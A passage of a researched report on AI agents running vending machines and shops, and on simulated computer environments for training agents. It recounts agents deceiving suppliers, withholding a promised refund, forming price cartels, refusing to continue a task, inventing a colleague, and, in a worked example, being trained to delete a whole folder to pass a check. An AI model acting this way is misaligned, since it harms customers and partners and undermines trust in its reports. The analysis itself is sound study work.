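Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first with an average net worth of $2,218, and OpenAI's o3-mini was second with $907. One person played through the same text interface for five hours and reached $844.

The totals are slightly unfair to the person, who gained $5.14 a day but got through only 67 simulated days. Sales in the o3-mini runs stopped after 86 days on average, so the runs lasted at least that long and o3-mini gained at most $4.73 a day, less than the person despite its higher total. None of Claude's runs lasted longer than 222 days, so it gained at least $7.74 a day, still more than the other two.

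Claude's results varied widely around its average. It increased its net worth in three runs out of five, and its worst run ended at $476, less than it started with. Two failures in five runs are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 5% to 85%. The single human run is even weaker evidence of how often people fail, though the player thought bankruptcy very unlikely.

Net worth also made some runs look more successful than they were. In its best run, Claude kept ordering new products when it could have refilled the machine from its own storeroom, and the unsold goods counted towards its score. Only one of the ten runs by Claude and o3-mini ended with more than $500 in cash.

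### How the runs broke down

Most breakdowns began with a small mistake about delivery times. The agent tried to stock the machine on the morning of the delivery date given in a supplier's email, but the goods often arrived later that day, so the attempt failed. The agents then tended to conclude that something was badly wrong, where a person would have waited or checked again.

In its shortest run, Claude declared the business closed after such a mistake. The program kept charging $2 a day, and Claude reported this to the FBI as a cybercrime. It then refused to go on because "the business is dead". The smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money and eventually gave him one second to pay $30,926.50. The worst o3-mini run ended with about 1,300 messages in which the model wrote that it was moving on to the next day without issuing the command to do so.

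Limited memory doesn't seem to explain why the agents stopped making sales. They could see only the last 30,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of their history and had to keep notes on the rest. Backlund and Petersson found almost no correlation (0.167) between the day a model's memory filled up and the day its sales stopped, but with only nine models, this doesn't rule out a strong link. Better evidence is that Claude kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory was full. GPT-4o mini also did worse when the researchers gave it more memory.

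### The shop in Anthropic's office

The office shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in June 2025, describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it for about a month under the name Claudius. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers over Slack, the office messaging system.

Claudius was good at finding suppliers of unusual goods and refused requests for dangerous ones, but it lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind. For a while it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. When employees started ordering tungsten cubes as a joke, it quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost, and its largest drop in net worth came from cubes it sold at a loss.

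Customers also talked Claudius into discounts. One employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when nearly all the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

On 31 March, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with "Sarah" from Andon Labs, though no such person worked there. When an Andon Labs employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service, and later claimed to have signed a contract in person at the address of the family in *The Simpsons*. The next morning it said it would deliver orders in a blue blazer and red tie. Employees reminded it that a language model can't wear clothes, and it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It then noticed that the date was 1 April. It wrote notes about a meeting that never took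 place, in which security had explained the whole thing as an April Fool's joke, and went back to work. Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode or why it ended.

### New tools, a human check and an AI boss

By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms, with more than $14,000 in sales, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), published in December, covers the second phase of Anthropic's own shop, which expanded to New York and London.

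Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0, and later 4.5, instead of the old model. It got a database of customers and orders, a web browser, and a stock list that showed what it had paid for each item. It could collect payment before ordering, but it couldn't make purchases itself, so a person checked each one. Its new instructions were to research prices and delivery times before quoting them.

Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and Cash approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. Some nights Cash and Claudius exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Anthropic suspects the business improved despite Cash, which ran on the same model as Claudius and shared its weaknesses.

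Weeks with a loss became rare. Anthropic gives much of the credit to the research step, which is plausible because that step raised prices, but there was no second shop without it for comparison. Employees had also grown tired of pressing for deals, which may also have helped.

Some employees had moved on to other tricks. Claudius and Cash were ready to fix a price for onions months ahead until an employee told them that a 1958 US law forbids it. Claudius offered a colleague $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage, to guard the fridge. It also accepted an unsupported claim about a vote and announced that an employee named Mihir was the new chief executive.

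Anthropic then let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* try both versions of the system. The reporters manipulated it into giving away its whole stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Its profits had become steadier when its customers were bored colleagues, but it was still vulnerable to strangers who were determined to manipulate it.

### What the simulation foretold

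The table compares the original simulation with the first phase in the office.

| | Vending-Bench | Project Vend, first phase |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | A formula that reacts to price | Employees who bargained, joked and made requests |
| Suppliers | GPT-4o, with data on real firms | Andon Labs staff, without Claudius knowing |
| Feedback | A morning sales report and error messages | Sales, plus constant comments from customers |
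| Physical work | A second agent | Andon Labs staff, for an hourly fee |
| Best-known agent | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
| Runs | Five | One |

The supplier row shows that the real shop was partly staged. Claudius's email tool couldn't reach the outside world, and Andon Labs acted as the wholesaler. The trial therefore provides little evidence about how Claude would deal with a wholesaler trying to make money from it. The customers were the most realistic part, though they were unusual in working for Anthropic, the company that built Claude.

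The simulation showed in advance one kind of failure that also occurred in the office, in which an agent gets a fact wrong and then keeps acting on the mistake. Simulated Claude wrongly believed a delivery had arrived and ended up closing the business, while Claudius quarreled with its restocking service over a colleague it had invented. Both also escalated, simulated Claude to the FBI and Claudius to office security.

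After breaking down, many simulated agents never resumed trading, while Claudius was back to normal by the next day. When the simulated agents stopped using their tools, the program only sent a standard reminder to continue, whereas people around Claudius told it what was wrong. Their corrections may not have caused its recovery, since Claudius came up with its own explanation for the episode, based on April Fool's Day. But neither of Anthropic's reports describes the shop ceasing to trade for weeks, which is how simulated runs usually ended.

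Claudius lost the most money by giving in to people who asked nicely, a failure that could not occur in Vending-Bench because simulated customers could not make requests. GPT-4o mini did set its prices too low in the simulation, but no customer had talked it into that. Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be helpful made it behave like a friend rather than a merchant. If so, the model already had this weakness, and a simulated customer who haggled might have exposed it. Other failures, such as an agent saying it is wearing a blazer, would have gone unnoticed even if they had occurred, because they don't reduce net worth.

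This comparison can't measure a sim-to-real gap in the sense used for the lamp shop, because no model did both jobs. Sonnet 3.7 might have run the simulated machine better than Sonnet 3.5 did, or given fewer discounts in the office with different instructions. One month in one office also can't show how often an identity crisis would occur.

### Vending-Bench 2 and the Arena

Andon Labs used what it learned from real machines to build a second version, Vending-Bench 2. It lasts a simulated year and adds problems the first version lacked, such as suppliers who try to cheat, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is now the bank balance alone, so unsold stock no longer counts. The leaderboard averages five runs per model, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

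Claude Opus 4.6 set a record in February 2026. The balances below come from a Sky News report carried in Gay Pages' *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026).

| Model | Average balance after a year | Share of $63,000 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | $3,591 | 6% |
| Gemini 3 | $5,478 | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,017 | 13% |

The $63,000 is Andon Labs' estimate of what a strong human strategy could earn, not a player's actual score. Epoch AI concludes that the best models achieve only a small fraction of skilled human performance. That may be right, but the one person who played the original version did worse than Claude. The final balance also doesn't show where the money was made or lost. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer vending benchmark, tries to address this general weakness of such scores.

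In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location and can email one another. In July 2026, Andon Labs reported on a contest between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the open-weight Kimi K3. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The figure may instead be Opus 5's score when playing alone, because it is more than Opus 4.6 made without competitors.

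### Cartels and unpaid refunds

Opus 4.6 set its record partly by cheating. It promised a customer a refund for an out-of-date Snickers, then reasoned that every dollar mattered and didn't pay. It falsely told a supplier that it bought from nobody else and got 40% off, according to the fan site Claude World's account of Andon Labs' post. In the Arena, it organised its competitors into a cartel that raised the price of water to $3. Futurism adds that it steered competitors to expensive suppliers and sold chocolate bars to a desperate one at a high markup.

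Later models differ more in behavior than their scores suggest. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports fewer cartels, no deception that the testers could find, and a lower score. Deception reappeared two weeks later with Claude Fable 5. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, the model invented a cheaper quote to pressure a supplier, and in another of the company's simulations it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

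It would be easy to conclude from Opus 4.8 that honesty costs money in this game, but the two models differ in too many other ways. GPT-5.5 also beat Opus 4.7 in the Arena with clean tactics, according to Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026). (Its source is Sam Altman, whose company makes GPT-5.5.)

The July contest shows why cartels in the Arena tend to be short-lived. The agents were paying $1.50 for a bottled drink, and Sol persuaded the others not to sell below $2.15. It then cut its own price to $2.14, as TechCrunch recounts in a passage quoted by Reece (2026). Suppose the three machines would sell 90 bottles between them. If all three keep the agreement, each sells 30 and earns

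30 × $0.65 = $19.50

If one charges a cent less and every customer notices, it earns

90 × $0.64 = $57.60

Opus 5 broke 11 truces, against two for Sol and one for Kimi K3. Those counts are hard to compare without knowing how many truces each model made. The refund figure is clearer. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 refunded customers $8.54 in total across six Arena runs. Opus 5 also recognised at one point that fixing prices might violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but later proposed similar schemes.

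### Would they cheat in a real shop?

One reason for doubt is that the models were told to do "whatever it takes" to maximise the balance after a year, whereas Claudius was only asked to make a profit. A model that lies under the first instruction may be following it too literally, much as the residents of Emergence World may have been playing the characters they were given.

Opus 4.6 also worked out that it was in a simulation, according to the Sky News report. That might explain the missing refund, much as playing a board game can explain why an otherwise honest person lies. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs doesn't find this reassuring. According to the Japanese news site TechFeed, he argues that nobody has established that models can tell a benchmark from a real business as reliably as people can tell a video game from real life.

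The office shop supports his point. It had real customers and real money, but a model looking for signs of a simulation could have found several. The email system couldn't send real emails, the wholesaler was actually running the experiment, and Claudius discovered that some of what it had been told about the setup was untrue.

In the office, by contrast, Claudius refunded too much, gave goods away and believed nearly everyone. That could be because its customers were real people who argued back, because its instructions were milder, or because Sonnet 4.5 is more accommodating than Opus 5. Running one model with the same instructions in both places would separate these explanations, but nobody has reported such a trial.

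Until then, the Arena results are a fair warning to a business that plans to give an agent a profit target and no other rules, but they don't show how likely a real customer is to go without a refund. Days before the July results, Anthropic had reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Both findings can be true, since Anthropic's audits and the Arena put the model under different kinds of pressure.

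### A shop with a lease

Andon Labs has since tried a much larger business, a shop in San Francisco. It signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, $100,000 and a company card to open the shop, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Andon Market opened on 10 April 2026. Luna hired decorators, interviewed applicants and took on two employees.

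Luna's mistakes were more like those in the first simulation than those in the Arena. Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026) reports that Luna kept ordering candles, bought 1,000 disposable toilet-seat covers for the staff but then put them on sale, and made scheduling errors that closed the shop for days. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had also bought stock it didn't need and lost track of when things would happen. Luna didn't always tell applicants that it was an AI.

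The shop had lost about $13,000 by the time of an early Bloomberg report, summarised in bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*. Luna calculated that the shop needed to take in about $500 a day to break even. If that means sales, the figure looks too low. Rent is $250 a day, and one employee working eight hours at $22 an hour costs another $176, leaving $74 for goods and everything else.

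People still handle much of what could go badly wrong. Andon Labs legally employs the staff and deals with personnel matters, so Luna didn't have the full powers of an employer when it decided in August to fire one of them. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose in the shop except marketing for Andon Labs. The founders say they use the shop to find out what agents can't yet do and to improve their benchmarks.

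A second agent, Mona, runs a café in Stockholm. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reported that business was booming after two weeks. That is too short a time to tell whether customers came because the café was well managed or because they were curious about an AI running it. In San Francisco, an SFGate reporter who visited five months after the opening found no customers. Vending-Bench supplies buyers for any product at a sensible price, so an agent can score well without having to attract customers.

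## Fake computers for training: simulated by a model or written as programs

Andon Labs built its simulated vending machine to test finished models. Developers also train agents in simulated environments, mostly imitations of the computers, websites and office software that the agents will later use.

Training takes far more attempts than testing. In *Agent World Model*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran 1,024 attempts per training round for up to 96 rounds, or nearly 100,000 attempts in total. An agent practising on a live email account would send some mistaken emails to real people.

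The developer usually can't reset a live system between attempts, either. Microsoft's *Echoverse*, a project that trains agents to operate websites, adds that public sites change over time and that some block automated visitors. The developer also sees only the screen, so another model has to judge from screenshots whether the agent succeeded, and the agent may learn to satisfy that judge instead of doing the task (reward hacking).

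One alternative is to have a language model simulate the system. In an early example, ToolEmu (2023), Yangjun Ruan and colleagues used a language model to simulate the tools that an agent called, so that they could look for risky behaviour without connecting real tools. ToolEmu was for testing agents. The same idea was behind ChatGPT's improvised terminals, and developers have since used it to train agents.

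### A model that predicts what a terminal prints

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (Alibaba's Qwen Team, 2026) presents a language model trained to imitate seven kinds of environment, including terminals, web search and phone screens. The model came out in June 2026 in two sizes, with 35 billion and 397 billion parameters.

The training material consists of more than 10 million records of real sessions. Suppose that in one of them, a user lists a folder with three files, deletes notes.txt and lists the folder again. The training program hides the last listing and has the model predict it. To get it right, the model has to use the earlier listing and leave out notes.txt. In general, the model computes a prediction ô of the next output:

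ôₜ₊₁ = f(c, o₁ … oₜ, a₁ … aₜ)

Here c is a description of the machine, the o's are the outputs so far, and the a's are the commands, including the latest one. The Qwen Team calls this next-state prediction, but the model writes only what would appear on the screen and doesn't keep a copy of the disk.

Training has three stages. In the first, the simulator learns to continue the records directly. In the second, it learns to reason before it writes. For example, it might work out that a web server never started because a program it needs is missing, so a request to the server will return nothing and the next program will report an error because its input is empty. The third stage is reinforcement learning, in which another model scores each prediction on qualities such as factual accuracy and consistency, and ordinary code checks some of the answers exactly. Without such checks, the simulator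 learned to raise its score by adding phrases such as "operation completed successfully".

On the Qwen Team's own test of simulators, the larger version averaged 58.7 out of 100, compared with 54.7 for the same model before this training and 58.3 for GPT-5.4. It scored 57.7 at simulating terminals, slightly behind Claude Opus 4.8. The differences between the top models are small. All of them were poor at imitating web search, where the best score was 37.8. A more useful test is whether an agent that practises in the simulation improves at anything outside it.

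### Practice in the simulation and on the real web

After the simulator's training ends, a second model, the agent, practices by sending it commands, and the simulator responds. A checking program or another model scores each attempt, and reinforcement learning uses the scores to train the agent.

The developer can also give the simulator instructions that the agent doesn't see. In one of the Qwen Team's examples, the simulated machine has only 2 GB of free disk space, so a large software package should download normally but fail while unpacking, and later commands should show that the disk is full. This situation might rarely come up on real machines, but the developer can produce it with a paragraph of text.

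These instructions made simulated practice much more effective. On MCPMark, a benchmark of multi-step tasks with tools such as databases and file systems, a 35-billion-parameter agent succeeded 21.5% of the time before practice, 24.6% after ordinary simulated practice, and 33.8% after practice with planned errors and withheld results. On Tool Decathlon, ordinary practice lowered the score from 32.4% to 31.5%, while the planned version raised it to 36.1%.

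The Qwen Team's claim that simulation can beat training on the real system comes from web search, not terminals. The team trained one agent with a live search engine and another in fictional worlds, where the simulator wrote all the search results and pages. It then tested both on WideSearch, a benchmark in which an agent fills in tables with facts from the web. The score, which penalizes both missing and wrong entries, rose from 34.0% to 50.3% for the agent trained in fictional worlds and to 45.6% for the one trained with the live search engine.

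The simulated search was also harder to use than the real one, though. The Qwen Team had told the simulator to keep complete answers out of the search results, so the agent had to open the pages. Over the course of training, it went from opening about 2.5 pages per task to 4. The agent trained on the real web went down to 1.5, since real search results often contained enough information. Opening more pages helps when filling in large tables but wastes time on simple questions. Part of the advantage may come from the harder exercise rather than from simulation. A fairer comparison would shorten the live search engine's results in the same way.

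The Qwen Team trained an agent model to predict terminal outputs, with no practice at carrying out tasks. It reports that the model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks on real command lines, rose from 33.3% to 39.6%. In one task, the trained model correctly predicted that a mail server would reject a message before checking the setting the model had planned to change, so the model changed a different setting. This suggests that learning how computers respond is useful in itself, but it doesn't show how well an agent learns from working in a simulated terminal.

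### Simia and UI-Simulator

Two earlier projects used general-purpose models as simulators, without special training. In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025), Li, Inan and colleagues describe a method called Simia. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5 and o4-mini examples of customer-service conversations, and the models invented 90,000 more, including the customer's requests, the agent's actions and the replies from a company database that did not exist.

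Li and colleagues trained small models on these conversations and tested them on the airline and shop tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark with working software in which a language model plays the customer. The average score of Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, rose from 23.8% to 49.3%. Training on the original examples alone raised it to 35.7%, about half of that gain. The examples also came from the same two lines of business as the test. Reinforcement learning with o4-mini as the environment added only 1.7 points, bringing the score to 51.0%.

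Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) did something similar with screens in *LLMs as Scalable, General-Purpose Simulators For Evolving Digital Agent Training*. In their UI-Simulator, GPT-4o-mini predicts in a sentence what a click will lead to, drafts the content of the new page, and then converts the draft into a structured list of buttons and text with their positions. Simple actions such as scrolling follow fixed rules.

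Training on these pages raised Llama-3-8B's success rate on WebArena, the suite of working websites, from 2.3% to 6.3% (from 19 to 51 of 812 tasks). On AndroidWorld, a set of 116 phone tasks, another small model went from 0% to 8.6%. Wang and colleagues collected a similar number of training records in the real test environments, and agents trained on those scored lower, at 4.3% on WebArena and 4.7% on AndroidWorld.

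Wang and colleagues explain that practice on the actual test sites helped less because an exploring agent often searched for products that the real shop didn't sell, or came to pages that needed a login, and learned little from either, while the simulator always had something to show. This is a plausible advantage of simulation, but the gap on WebArena is only 16 tasks and could be due to chance. The agents also still failed more than nine times out of ten. Having the agent first look up which products the shop sold might also have removed the problem.

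### How often simulators lose track

All these simulators can produce a convincing reply while getting the underlying facts wrong. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens on 400 single steps from 167 programmed environments, such as a fund manager's records or a login system. For each step, the researchers gave a model the complete stored data, the agent's action and the program code that carries it out. The model had to predict the reply and list every change to the data, and they compared its answer with what the program did.

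The seven tested models got the data right 99–100% of the time when nothing changed, but only 10–23% of the time when something did. They were right in 36–72% of cases with one change and in 0–4% with five.

A program that always answered "nothing changed" would score 100% on unchanged data, so the near-perfect scores there are less impressive than they look. That program would score 25% on the whole test, while the models scored between 32.5% and 42.3%.

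The low scores somewhat exaggerate the problem, too. One step checks a one-time passcode and updates five items, including the exact time of the check. None of the seven models got the time right, and none could have, since it comes from a clock. A wrong time would rarely matter to an agent in training, but it made the whole answer count as wrong. The models also answered without reasoning first, whereas the Qwen Team's simulator reasons before every reply.

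More worryingly, on steps with three or more changes, four of the models gave a perfectly correct reply in 50–64% of the cases where they got the data wrong. An agent would see no sign of the error until it returned to that data. Liu and colleagues supplied the correct data at every step, so their figures don't include changes that a simulator forgets over a long session.

### The deleted file that comes back

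Suppose an agent has to delete old.log from a folder and confirm that it's gone. It runs the right command, and the simulated terminal correctly prints nothing. Several commands later, the agent lists the folder. The simulator bases its output on the listing from the start of the session, so it still includes old.log.

The agent now has good reason to think the deletion failed. On some attempts it reports the problem and stops, but on others it deletes the entire folder. The simulator handles the folder deletion correctly, so old.log no longer appears. If the judge checks only whether old.log is missing at the end, deleting the folder earns full marks.

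A common form of reinforcement learning, used by both Simia and Agent World Model, compares attempts at the same task:

advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

Attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Say the agent makes 16 attempts, and the file comes back in eight of them. In four of those eight, the agent deletes the folder and scores 1. In the other four, it reports the problem and scores 0. The eight attempts without the error all score 1. The average is then 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the advantages are

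deleting the folder: (1 − 0.75) / 0.43 ≈ +0.6

reporting the problem: (0 − 0.75) / 0.43 ≈ −1.7

Training therefore pushes the agent towards deleting the folder and away from reporting the problem, although its first command was correct every time. The agent could also learn not to check its work, because an attempt that ends right after the deletion never reaches the faulty listing.

On a real computer, a deleted file usually reappears for a reason. Another program may still be writing to it, or a colleague may have restored it from a backup. An agent acting on the habit it learned in the simulation would delete the colleague's folder.

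The risk grows with the length of the session, as it did in ChatGPT's improvised terminal, and the Qwen Team's terminal sessions average only 12 commands. The team also found that its simulations became less faithful when the initial description of the machine lacked detail.

### A thousand generated applications

For Agent World Model, Wang, Xu and colleagues at the University of North Carolina and the data company Snowflake had GPT-5 write 1,000 small applications, such as online shops, travel sites and workflow tools. A database stores the applications' files, bookings or payments, so a deleted item stays deleted.

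GPT-5 built each application in stages. It was given the names of 100 popular websites and made up descriptions of 1,000 services, leaving out those that mainly display information. For each service, it wrote ten tasks that a user might want done. It then designed a database to support the tasks, filled it with invented records, and wrote the tools that let an agent read or change them. The average application has 35 tools, 18.5 database tables, 129 records and almost 2,000 lines of code. After the main stages, the pipeline ran the new code. If it crashed, GPT-5 got the error message and tried again, up to five times.

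The whole process cost about 57 cents per application, about a hundredth of the $60 that Savadikar and colleagues spent on a synthetic shop. But Agent World Model's applications have no pages. The agent calls their tools directly, so it can't learn to find a button on a page.

For every task, GPT-5 also wrote a program that compares the database before and after the agent's work. In a clinic's booking system, for example, the program might check that an appointment has moved from Tuesday to Friday. GPT-5 then reads the results of the check and the record of what the agent did, and decides the score. It uses the record because the application may be faulty. If a bug prevents a correct command from changing the database, the check alone would count this as the agent's failure. A completed task earns 1 and a partly completed one 0.1. A badly formed command ends the attempt with a score of −1.

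Wang and colleagues trained agents with each kind of scoring. On τ²-bench, the 8-billion-parameter agent scored 33.5% with the combined method, 29.6% with the database check alone and 26.4% with GPT-5's judgement alone. To test the judge's consistency, they had models judge the same 100 attempts five times. GPT-5.1 changed its verdict about 9% of the time. A comparison with human judges would have been better evidence that the verdicts were right, since a consistent judge can still be wrong.

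### Results on three outside benchmarks

For comparison, Wang and colleagues trained another agent on the same tasks and tools, but had GPT-5 make up the tools' replies instead of running the programs. The table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Benchmark | Before training | After practice with GPT-5 as simulator | After practice in the programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCLv3 | 53.83 | 52.53 | 65.94 |
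| τ²-bench | 26.44 | 31.30 | 33.45 |
| MCP-Universe | 6.70 | 6.15 | 11.17 |

BFCLv3 mainly tests whether a model chooses the right tool and fills in its details correctly. Most of the gain there came from the easier questions, where the score rose by 26.7 points, compared with 1.1 on the hardest. MCP-Universe is the most realistic of the three because its tasks use real online services, such as maps and financial data. Its percentages match whole numbers of tasks out of 179, so the trained agent solved 20 tasks and the untrained one solved 12. That gain is encouraging, but it could be due to chance. The 4-billion-parameter agent went from 11 tasks to 12.

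The 8-billion-parameter agent also became worse at recognising when not to use a tool. On BFCLv3 requests that none of the available tools can fulfil, where the model should call none, its score fell from 76.4 to 70.8. Its training had included no tasks that it should refuse, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the scoring encouraged it to use tools every time. The larger and smaller agents' scores on these requests barely changed.

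Stored data alone doesn't guarantee that training will transfer. Training in EnvScaler, another set of programmed environments, raised the 8-billion-parameter agent's τ²-bench score to 39.4%, more than Agent World Model did, but lowered its BFCLv3 score to 36.8. Wang and colleagues think that EnvScaler's tasks may overlap with those in τ²-bench. They also found that variety matters. An agent trained in only ten of their applications got much worse, while training in 100 and then 526 brought steady improvement.

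### Echoverse inside and outside its own worlds

Microsoft built only 12 environments but put much more work into each. Ten imitate familiar kinds of software, such as email, banking and health records, and the other two each train one skill, either choosing dates or filtering search results. Unlike the agents in Agent World Model, Microsoft's agent works through web pages. A message sent in the fake email program appears in the recipient's inbox, and a cancelled meeting disappears from both people's calendars.

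GPT-5.4 first solved tasks in these worlds, and a 9-billion-parameter model learned to imitate the successful attempts. Its score rose from 36.5% to 67.1%, compared with 80.7% for GPT-5.4. Microsoft measured these figures inside its own worlds. On live websites, the gains were much smaller:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's own worlds | 36.5% | 67.1% |
| WebVoyager (live websites) | 66.5% | 71.5% |
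| Online-Mind2Web (live websites) | 40.5% | 43.4% |

Microsoft attributes the difference to the choice of tests. It says the live benchmarks mostly involve finding information on public sites, while agents in its simulated worlds learn to change things behind a login. As evidence, it reports that adding its imitation of a code-hosting site to the training raised the score on the real GitHub from 58.5% to 63.4%. But these percentages match 24 and 26 successes out of 41, so the gain is only two tasks.

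More practice in the same worlds didn't help much either. When Microsoft increased the number of recorded attempts from 6,400 to 20,000, the WebVoyager score rose by less than a point and the Online-Mind2Web score fell by about three. Adding new kinds of worlds helped more, which agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding about variety.

Training in a more detailed practice world also seems to improve an agent's performance on the real site. Microsoft built a simple and a detailed practice world for the AI site Hugging Face. Training in the simple one left the agent's score on the real site at 48%, while training in the detailed one raised it to 65%. For the recipe site Allrecipes, the simple world lowered the score from 80% to 75% and the detailed one raised it to 85%, though each of those differences may be only a task or two. Microsoft thinks an agent can repeat useless clicks in a simple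 world without consequence.

### Breadth, consistency and cost

A model can simulate software for which no usable copy exists, such as a hospital's internal system, and can produce a rare error on request. In a programmed environment, someone has to write the error into the code. But programmed environments are no longer limited to a few built by hand, because a model can write a thousand of them for under $600.

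Programs have bugs too. When two language models inspected 100 of Agent World Model's applications, one found bugs in 74 and the other in 83, and the bugs made 12–14% of the tasks impossible. In Microsoft's imitation of a holiday-rental site, a faulty control for the number of guests prevented the site from registering correct bookings. An agent that trains with this fault gets no credit for doing the right thing, much like the agent that reports the reappearing file. But a program makes the same mistake each time, so a developer can find and repair it, whereas a simulator's mistake may not happen again when the developer looks for it. After Microsoft fixed the control, the share of those rental bookings that an agent could complete rose from 48% to 78%.

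Programs are also cheaper to run, since a simulator needs a model call for every reply. With up to 20 actions per attempt, the training in Agent World Model could need nearly 2 million replies. If each call cost one cent, they would cost almost $20,000. The Qwen Team recommends simulation for its range and the control it gives, and doesn't claim that it is cheaper.

Scoring is easier to trust when there is a database to inspect. In Simia's reinforcement learning, o4-mini both made up the environment's replies and judged whether the agent had succeeded. If o4-mini wrongly wrote that a refund had gone through, there was no database record to check that against.

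For ordinary office software with clear rules, programs look like the better choice on this evidence. Programs did better in Agent World Model's direct comparison, but the simulator was GPT-5 with no special training or instructions about which errors to introduce. The Qwen Team got much better results with a simulator that had both. For its fictional worlds, the team also took the correct answers from a stored database of 300 to 500 invented records, so its most successful simulation was partly programmed. Nobody has yet compared a simulator of that kind with programs on the same tasks.

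### From another benchmark to deployment

In the plain-language summary of *Agent World Model*, Wang and colleagues conclude that "practice transfers from synthetic to real", but most of their evidence comes from training agents in one simulated setting and testing them in another. In τ²-bench, for example, the airline is fictional and a language model simulates the customer. A gain there shows that the agent learned more than the quirks of its training environment, but not that it can serve a real airline's customers.

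Benchmarks on live services come closer to deployment, but they leave out much of what makes it difficult. Wang and colleagues skipped the tasks in MCP-Universe that required logging in to GitHub or Notion. The live websites in Microsoft's tests are mostly public, but most of the work Microsoft wants to automate takes place in private accounts. The main evidence of how well an agent does that work is still its score in the simulated environment.

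Success rates also treat all failures alike. An agent that gives up on a task and one that deletes a colleague's folder both score zero. Suppose that after training, an agent completes 700 of every 1,000 tasks instead of 600, but does serious damage ten times instead of once. The benchmark shows a ten-point gain, but the agent's owner might well prefer the old version.

A developer could check whether an agent picked up dangerous habits in training by giving the old and new agents similar real tasks and having a person approve or refuse each action that can't be undone. The developer would then compare how many actions the person refused for each agent, because success rates wouldn't reveal these habits.

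## What agents carry over from games and from flawed training tasks

Training on simulated computers lets an agent practise tasks similar to its later work. Researchers have also trained language models on tasks that don't resemble that work and measured the effects on the models' performance and behaviour in other settings. In one experiment, a model that practised only simple games got better at mathematics. In another, models that learned to cheat on programming exercises also misbehaved in situations unrelated to programming.

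### Playing against oneself

In self-play, one model plays both sides of a game and learns from the results. AlphaGo, which mastered the board game Go, learned partly this way. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) applied self-play to language models with three text games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a three-card version of poker) and Simple Negotiation, in which two players trade resources that they value differently.

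The winner scores 1, the loser −1, and a draw gives both players 0. The rules decide who won, so nobody has to write exercises or mark answers. The opponent also improves as fast as the player. At three points in training, the model won 51–52% of its games against a slightly older version of itself.

One difficulty is that the two roles are not equal, since whoever moves first in tic-tac-toe has an advantage. The training program therefore keeps a running average of the results for each role in each game, and subtracts it from the latest result:

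advantage = result − average result for that role

Each player's average reward is subtracted from its reward for a game. If the first player averages 0.4 and the second −0.4, a win worth 1 counts as 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second. Without this correction, the model soon stopped writing out its reasoning before it moved, and its score on mathematics problems fell from 35% to 12%.

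### The effect on tests without games

Liu and colleagues tested the models on six sets of mathematics problems, a set of graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and a broad academic exam (MMLU-Pro). The table shows the average score on all eight. The middle column is for models that learned by imitating 25,000 games a larger model had won, instead of playing themselves.

| Model | Before | After imitating games | After self-play |
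|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

Qwen3-4B-Base improved on every test. Its largest gain was on AMC-23, a set of competition problems, where it went from 42.4% to 61.6%. Training on Kuhn poker alone brought its average to 43.4%, nearly as high as training on all three games together.

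The first three models in the table are base models, which have been trained to continue text but not yet to act as assistants. They gained 8 to 10.5 points, while the other two models, which had already had assistant training, gained 2.0 and 1.4. The base models may therefore have learned some things from games that ordinary training would have taught them anyway.

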